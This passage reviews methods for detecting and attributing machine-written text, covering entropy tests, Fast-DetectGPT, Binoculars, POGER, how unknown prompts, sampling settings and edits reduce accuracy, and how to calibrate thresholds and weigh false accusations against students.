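The evidence gives little reason to use re-sampling to decide whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Someone with labelled examples can train a classifier such as RoBERTa or SeqXGPT, and someone without them can score the text with an open stand-in model. Radvand and colleagues did the latter with Falcon-RW-1B, a small open model, on unedited texts from RAID, a large public benchmark covering eleven source models. Their entropy test needed no access to any source model and, at a 5% false-positive rate, caught 82.5% of machine texts, compared with 79.6% for Binoculars and 73.6% for Fast-DetectGPT. That false-positive rate is too high for accusing individuals.

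The stand-in must be chosen carefully. When *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* used Gemma 7B to score Reddit posts, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC averaged 0.83 over twelve source models but was only 0.48 on GPT-4 Turbo. A detector that seems to work on a dozen open models may therefore be useless on the commercial one that people use. GPT-J, an older model, was a better stand-in for all three detectors in that test.

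D&R is another option when the source model is unknown and some labelled texts are available. On its four long-text collections, it detected 75% to 91% of texts by four recent commercial models at a 1% false-positive rate. The models produced those texts by paraphrasing human originals, so D&R may perform differently on essays written from a short prompt.

Attribution depends much more on access to the candidate models. With exact probabilities, choosing the model with the lowest log-perplexity works well and needs no training. Radvand and colleagues tested this rule on 300-token texts by Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. It wrongly attributed at most 2% of the other models' texts to any one model, and it missed at most 4% of a model's own texts in six of eight cases. In the other two, both for Llama 3, it missed 14% of news texts and 10% of Wikipedia texts. Llama 3's texts were probably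 harder to attribute because it is closely related to Llama 2. Radvand and colleagues did not test the rule with sampled probabilities.

When the candidate models return only text, POGER has the best published results. Its F1 averages 91.6 over the seven models in Shi and colleagues' test, compared with 40.5 for DNA-GPT. DNA-GPT had the easier task because it did not have to consider a human author, but it also had no training. Someone who cannot collect labelled texts from every candidate can use DNA-GPT to choose which model to investigate, but it is too inaccurate to establish which one wrote the text.

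In the table below, "log-probabilities for submitted text" excludes interfaces that report log-probabilities only for words the model generates. Those interfaces belong in the text-only rows unless the operator is willing to request one token at every position.

| Access and data available | Did a person or a machine write it? | Which model wrote it? |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities from every suspected model | Entropy test or Fast-DetectGPT | Lowest log-perplexity, once an entropy test has ruled out a human author |
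| A few log-probabilities per position for submitted text | Fast-DetectGPT with Glimpse | Lowest log-perplexity, if every candidate reports the probability of each word in the text |
| Text only, plus labelled texts by people and every candidate | RoBERTa, or SeqXGPT with open stand-in models | POGER, if the budget allows 1,000 draws per candidate |
| Text only, with no labelled texts for training | Entropy test or Fast-DetectGPT with a tested stand-in model | DNA-GPT, as a lead to investigate |
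| No access to the source model, but some labelled texts | D&R, using any capable model to restore the word order | A classifier such as T5-Sentinel, if the labelled texts cover every candidate |
| No access to the source model and no labelled texts for training | Entropy test or Fast-DetectGPT with a tested stand-in model | No suitable method |

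## Unknown prompts, edited texts and setting the threshold

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from unedited texts that known models wrote at known settings, and researchers usually chose the threshold using the same texts they tested. Someone checking a real essay rarely knows the prompt, the settings or even the model, and the writer may have edited the text. Each of these unknowns can lower accuracy, and some can make machine text score as more human than human text.

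### The missing prompt

A model generates text in response to a prompt, but the detector usually has only the text. *The Impact of Prompts on Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Text* (Taguchi, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) recounts how the developers of Binoculars illustrated this problem with the prompt "Write about a capybara astronomer".

Suppose the model's story begins "Every night, the capybara". With the prompt, "capybara" might have a probability of 0.5. Without the prompt, the probability might be 0.00001, which would raise the word's surprise from 0.69 to 11.51 nats. In a 200-word story, that one word would add 0.054 to the log-perplexity. Four such words would add about 0.22, over four times the typical chance variation in the average for a text of that length. The effect should be greatest near the beginning, because later mentions of the capybara are predictable from the story itself.

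Taguchi and colleagues measured the effect on news. They had Llama 2 7B Chat summarize 200 human-written texts from a collection of BBC articles. Each detector then scored the summaries twice, once alone and once together with the request and the original article. Binoculars used two versions of the small model Phi-1.5, and the other detectors used GPT-2 XL. The figures are AUROC.

| Detector | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
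|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.474 | 0.998 |
| DetectGPT | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.819 | 0.958 |
| Binoculars | 0.877 | 0.999 |

The figures in the second column are probably too high, because the researchers put the prompt in front of the machine texts but scored the human texts alone. A summary is much easier to predict when the article comes before it, so this procedure would have separated the two groups to some extent even if people had written both. An operator also couldn't follow this procedure without already knowing which texts were machine-generated.

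The figures without the prompt don't have this flaw, and they are still poor. The missing prompt was one handicap, but the tests also used an old model, GPT-2 XL, as a stand-in and gave DetectGPT only five altered copies per text instead of the usual 100.

Fast-DetectGPT lost less accuracy than DetectGPT, probably because it compares each word with the alternatives at the same position. When the topic is unknown, the model's entropy and the surprise both rise, and the rise in entropy offsets part of the error. The entropy test should benefit in the same way, though the experiment did not include it.

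Radvand and colleagues did not test hidden prompts in their sampling experiments. Their models continued the first 30 tokens of a human text, and those tokens stayed in the passage. The detection rates they report for sampled probabilities may therefore be too high for essays written from an unknown request. POGER's sampling requests did leave out the questions that the texts answered, but its trained network could learn to allow for the missing questions.

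A teacher often knows the assignment question, if not the student's exact prompt. Putting the question in front of every passage restores some of the missing context, as long as the detector does the same for the human texts used to set the threshold. Leaving the opening words out of the score may also help, since Wu and colleagues found the most fluctuation there. A detector could also try several plausible prompts and keep the most machine-like score, but this gives human texts more chances to look machine-written too, so it needs a stricter threshold.

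Hidden reasoning has the same effect as a second missing prompt, because it comes before the answer and influences the wording, but an outsider cannot include it when scoring the text. One way to estimate how much this harms detection is to have an open reasoning model write some texts, then score them with and without the reasoning in front.

### The missing model

If the true author is not on the list of candidates, the lowest-log-perplexity rule and POGER will still attribute the text to one of the candidates. A poor fit to every candidate is a warning sign, for example when the text's log-perplexity is far above the entropy even under the best match. An operator should then report "none of these" instead of the closest candidate.

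Leaving a model out of the training data matters less when a classifier only has to decide whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, trained five classifiers on ChatGPT's answers and tested them on answers by five other, open models. RoBERTa's AUROC stayed between 0.976 and 0.993 on the same collection of questions. Models similar to ChatGPT were not necessarily easier to detect. Two Qwen models caused the largest drops in AUROC, although their answers were the closest to ChatGPT's in one classifier's internal representation.

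Changing the questions lowered some classifiers' scores more. On a second collection, DeBERTa fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 whichever model had written the answers, while ELECTRA stayed between 0.91 and 0.97. Most of the questions in both collections come from the same Reddit forum, so DeBERTa's drop may reflect a fault in that classifier more than a difference between the texts.

Re-sampling is particularly hard to use once a model has been withdrawn. The detector needs samples of the model's next word after the exact words of the suspect passage, and nobody can collect those before the passage exists. People can, however, store examples of the model's writing in advance and use them later to train a classifier or adjust a stand-in model. Anyone who expects to check GPT-4.1's writing after its shutdown in January 2027 would benefit from collecting examples before then.

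### Settings that reverse the signal

*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, from October 2025, tested 37 settings for sampling words from one model. The researchers took 2,000 human texts from RAID and had Llama 3.2 3B write a counterpart to each at every setting. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars scored the texts with that model and its instruction-trained version, which should have given both detectors an advantage. The DNA-GPT figures below are for continuations at its usual temperature of 0.7. A repetition penalty makes words that have already appeared less likely to appear again.

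| Setting used to write the text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | DNA-GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Repetition penalty 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

An AUROC of 0.02 is much worse than guessing. Almost every machine text scored as more human than almost every human text.

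A small rise in temperature can have this effect because a vocabulary contains so many unlikely tokens. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and 50,000 others share the remaining 0.01 equally, the combined share of the others rises to about 4% at a temperature of 1.1 and to 26% at 1.3. In the study, average perplexity (the exponential of the log-perplexity) was 14 for human texts, 11 for machine texts at a temperature of 0.9, and 612 for machine texts at 1.1.

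Much of the text written at high temperatures was nonsense, so a reader would notice the problem without a detector. Several current commercial models also don't let users raise the temperature. The reversal is therefore mainly a concern with open models, whose users control every setting. The researchers note that a second threshold could catch texts that are too surprising to be human, but this would risk wrongly flagging people with unusual vocabularies.

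DNA-GPT's AUROC exceeded 0.85 at only three of the 36 adjusted settings: a temperature of 0.5, and top-p values of 0.3 and 0.5. All three make a model repeat its most probable phrases. Producing the continuations at a temperature of 1 hardly changed the results. The researchers thought this suggested that their tests were far from the conditions DNA-GPT was designed for, since its developers had worked mainly with much larger models. Still, an operator who doesn't know how a text was generated can't assume that one of the favourable settings was used.

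Training on a mixture of all the settings solved most of the problem for a RoBERTa classifier, which was then at least 95% accurate at every setting. When trained only on temperatures below 1, it was 63% accurate on temperatures above 1. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars improved only slightly when given a distribution averaged over all the settings, and the reversal remained.

The RAID results suggest that some fixed formulas work better than others. On text that open models without chat training wrote with ordinary sampling and a repetition penalty, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each caught 0.6% at a 5% false-positive rate, while Radvand and colleagues' entropy test caught 73.3%. The gap is surprising because the entropy test and Fast-DetectGPT use nearly the same statistic. It may come from the scoring models or from how each program turns its score into a verdict, and it needs a direct comparison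 before anyone relies on it.

Baidya and colleagues also report a "polarity inversion" in modern models, but they use the term for a different finding, that machine text had lower perplexity than human text. Most probability-based detectors already assume this pattern. Under GPT-2 XL, the median perplexity was 6.4 for ChatGPT's answers and 26.4 for people's. Across all their tests, the machine median was 0.24 to 0.45 times the human one. A detector that treated high perplexity as a sign of machine writing did worse than guessing on these texts, and reversing its score gave AUROCs of about 0.89 to 0.93.

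The machine texts in that test came from GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It does show how easily someone can get the direction wrong. A short trial on labelled texts will reveal the mistake, because the AUROC will be well below 0.5.

### Edited text

Editing makes machine text harder to recognise, and how much harder depends on the kind of edit. In Radvand and colleagues' RAID test with a stand-in model, the entropy test caught 82.5% of unedited machine texts at a 5% false positive rate, but 74.2% after paraphrasing and 48.6% after synonym swaps. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT caught only 43.5% and 34.0% of the synonym-swapped texts.

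Paraphrasing probably harms detection less than synonym swaps do, because the paraphraser is itself a language model and tends to choose likely words. A synonym swap can insert a word that a model would be unlikely to choose there, which raises the log-perplexity.

The detector in these tests had exact probabilities from the stand-in model, so the results do not measure re-sampling. Re-sampling would probably be affected at least as much, because many of the substituted words would not appear among 100 draws and their scores would depend on the floor.

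Trained classifiers have also had mixed results. Baidya and colleagues had a small Qwen model rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each collection, first lightly and then heavily. On the first collection, heavy rewriting lowered RoBERTa's AUROC from 0.990 to 0.962 and DistilBERT's from 0.990 to 0.857. Light rewriting made most texts slightly easier to detect, perhaps because the second model added its own patterns. Baidya and colleagues report that light rewriting had this effect without exception, but their table shows DistilBERT's AUROC falling to 0.951.

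Operators can undo some superficial changes, such as extra spaces, before scoring. They should also test the detector on edited examples. Machine-generated text may pass because someone edited it, so accuracy on untouched output will overstate how many real cases the detector catches.

### Setting the threshold on human texts

The operator should set the threshold on texts that people are known to have written:

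1. Collect human texts of the same kind, length and level as those to be checked.
2. Score them exactly as the detector will score new texts, with the same model version, number of draws, floor and added prompt.
3. Set the threshold so that at most 1% of them fall on the machine side.
4. Check the false-positive rate on a second set of human texts, and use labelled machine texts to see how many the detector catches.

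Old essays were written without AI, but using them to set the threshold has drawbacks. Some may be in the scoring model's training data, which makes them look machine-written and makes the threshold too cautious. They may also differ from the work of current students, who use grammar checkers and other writing tools.

Conformal calibration turns this procedure into a guarantee. Suppose a higher score $s$ means more machine-like, and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the scores of $n$ human texts. For a new text, the detector computes

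$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of human texts with } s_i \ge s}{n+1}$$

and flags the text if $p$ is at most 0.01. If four of 499 human essays score at least as high as the suspect one, $p$ is 5/500, or exactly 0.01, and the detector flags it.

If a person wrote the new text and it is of the same kind as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 500, so its chance of being in the top five is 1%. This holds for any score, including one computed from rough sampled probabilities, and doesn't depend on the theoretical assumptions behind the entropy test.

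With $n$ human texts, the smallest possible $p$ is $1/(n+1)$, so a detector needs at least 99 of them to flag anything at the 1% level. The guarantee on the false-positive rate holds only on average over the possible sets of human texts. With a set of 99, there is a 14% chance that the actual rate is above 2%. With 999, that chance is below 1%.

Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a detection framework on this idea, according to Radvand and colleagues, who note that it limits false positives but gives no guarantee about how many machine texts it catches. The framework also assumes that new texts come from the same source as the human texts used for calibration.

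That assumption is easy to break. When *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* replaced the BBC articles in its test set with human news from other outlets, the accuracy of its best-trained classifier fell to 72% on average. Fast-DetectGPT's results also vary greatly from one set of texts to another. *FIBER* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.600 for it on 32,000 texts from several fields and 0.922 on a separate test. A threshold that suits one of those collections could fail on the other.

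An acceptable overall false-positive rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If a detector wrongly flags 0.5% of 900 native speakers and 5.5% of 100 second-language writers, the overall rate is still 1%. Radvand and colleagues cite work by Liang and colleagues (2023) in which detectors misclassified 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. Those detectors were trained classifiers, but second-language writers may also choose more predictable words, which would affect any test based on surprise. Where there are enough texts, it is worth checking the false-positive rate separately for each group and text length.

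Radvand and colleagues recommend a stricter test, with a small tolerance $t$, when a positive result can lead to punishment, and a larger $t$ when the result only selects cases for a person to review.

### How many flags are wrong

A 1% false-positive rate means that the detector flags 1% of human-written texts. The share of flagged texts that are human-written also depends on what fraction of machine-generated texts the detector catches and what fraction of the tested texts are machine-generated.

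In the earlier example of 1,000 factual texts, 100 of them by machine, the detector flagged 24 machine texts and nine human ones, so 27% of its accusations were wrong. That example used the weakest of the three results on Wikipedia passages with 1,000 draws per position. In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of the texts are machine-written, the detector catches a share $d$ of them, and $f$ is the false-positive rate, then

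$$\text{share of flags that are wrong} = \frac{f(1-\pi)}{f(1-\pi)+d\pi}$$

The same detector gives very different results in different classes:

| Machine texts in 1,000 | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 100 | 24 | 9 | 27% |
| 300 | 72 | 7 | 9% |
| 500 | 120 | 5 | 4% |

Nobody knows how many texts in a real class are machine-generated, so the operator can't tell which row of the table applies. The operator can only work out a range, and should do so before deciding how much to trust a flag.

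A pass is even weaker evidence. If 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written, the detector leaves 967 unflagged, including 76 of the machine-written ones. An unflagged text therefore still has an 8% chance of being machine-written, barely lower than the 10% chance before the test.

A second flagged essay by the same student can add very little evidence, because someone whose style is unusually predictable may trigger the detector every time. A human writer's chance of having both essays flagged would be 1 in 10,000 only if the errors were independent.

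FIBER, Li and colleagues' detector, combines the Fast-DetectGPT score, the verdicts of several other detectors and the base rate (the share of machine texts in past data) to estimate the probability that a machine wrote the text. To weight the other detectors' verdicts, it uses a model from educational testing, treating the detectors as pupils and the texts as exam questions.

FIBER raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.664 on the large benchmark, but its accuracy was only 62%, where guessing would give 50% because half the texts were machine-generated. On the separate test it scored 0.889, below Fast-DetectGPT alone. An operator who assumed the benchmark's 50% base rate in a class where 10% of essays are machine-written would overestimate the probability that a given essay is one of them. Evidence that justifies a 90% probability at a base rate of 50% justifies only 50% at a base rate of 10%.

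### False accusations

Wrong flags have already led to litigation. Radvand and colleagues describe *Matter of Newby v. Adelphi University*, a 2026 case in which a New York court annulled an academic-integrity finding that involved a 100% score from Turnitin, a commercial checking service. By their account, the university failed to consider contrary evidence or give the student a meaningful chance to be heard, and the court ordered it to expunge the record. On that description, the fault was in the procedure, so a more accurate detector would not have fixed it.

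Radvand and colleagues report that Vanderbilt switched off Turnitin's AI detector because it could not see how the tool produced its results, and that the University of Pittsburgh and Johns Hopkins did the same over false positives. In publishing, where an author can lose a contract over an accusation, organisations have warned against treating the results of opaque detectors as conclusive.

Re-sampling is easier to inspect than a commercial score. An operator can keep the requests, the counts for each word, the model version, the date, the floor and the human texts used to set the threshold, so an independent expert can check the calculation. The expert can repeat the draws only while the provider still offers the same model. Even then, a full record can show that the operator followed the method, but it can't rule out that the student happens to write predictably.

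Asking a chatbot is a poor way to find out whether a machine wrote an essay. When Baidya and colleagues had Mistral 7B try to distinguish its own answers from people's, its AUROC was between 0.363 and 0.540.

According to the October 2025 study of settings, detectors should never be the only basis for punishment. Drafts, notes, a document's editing history and a conversation about the essay can provide evidence that doesn't depend on word probabilities. A flag is a reason to look at this evidence, and the student should have the chance to supply it before anyone decides the case.
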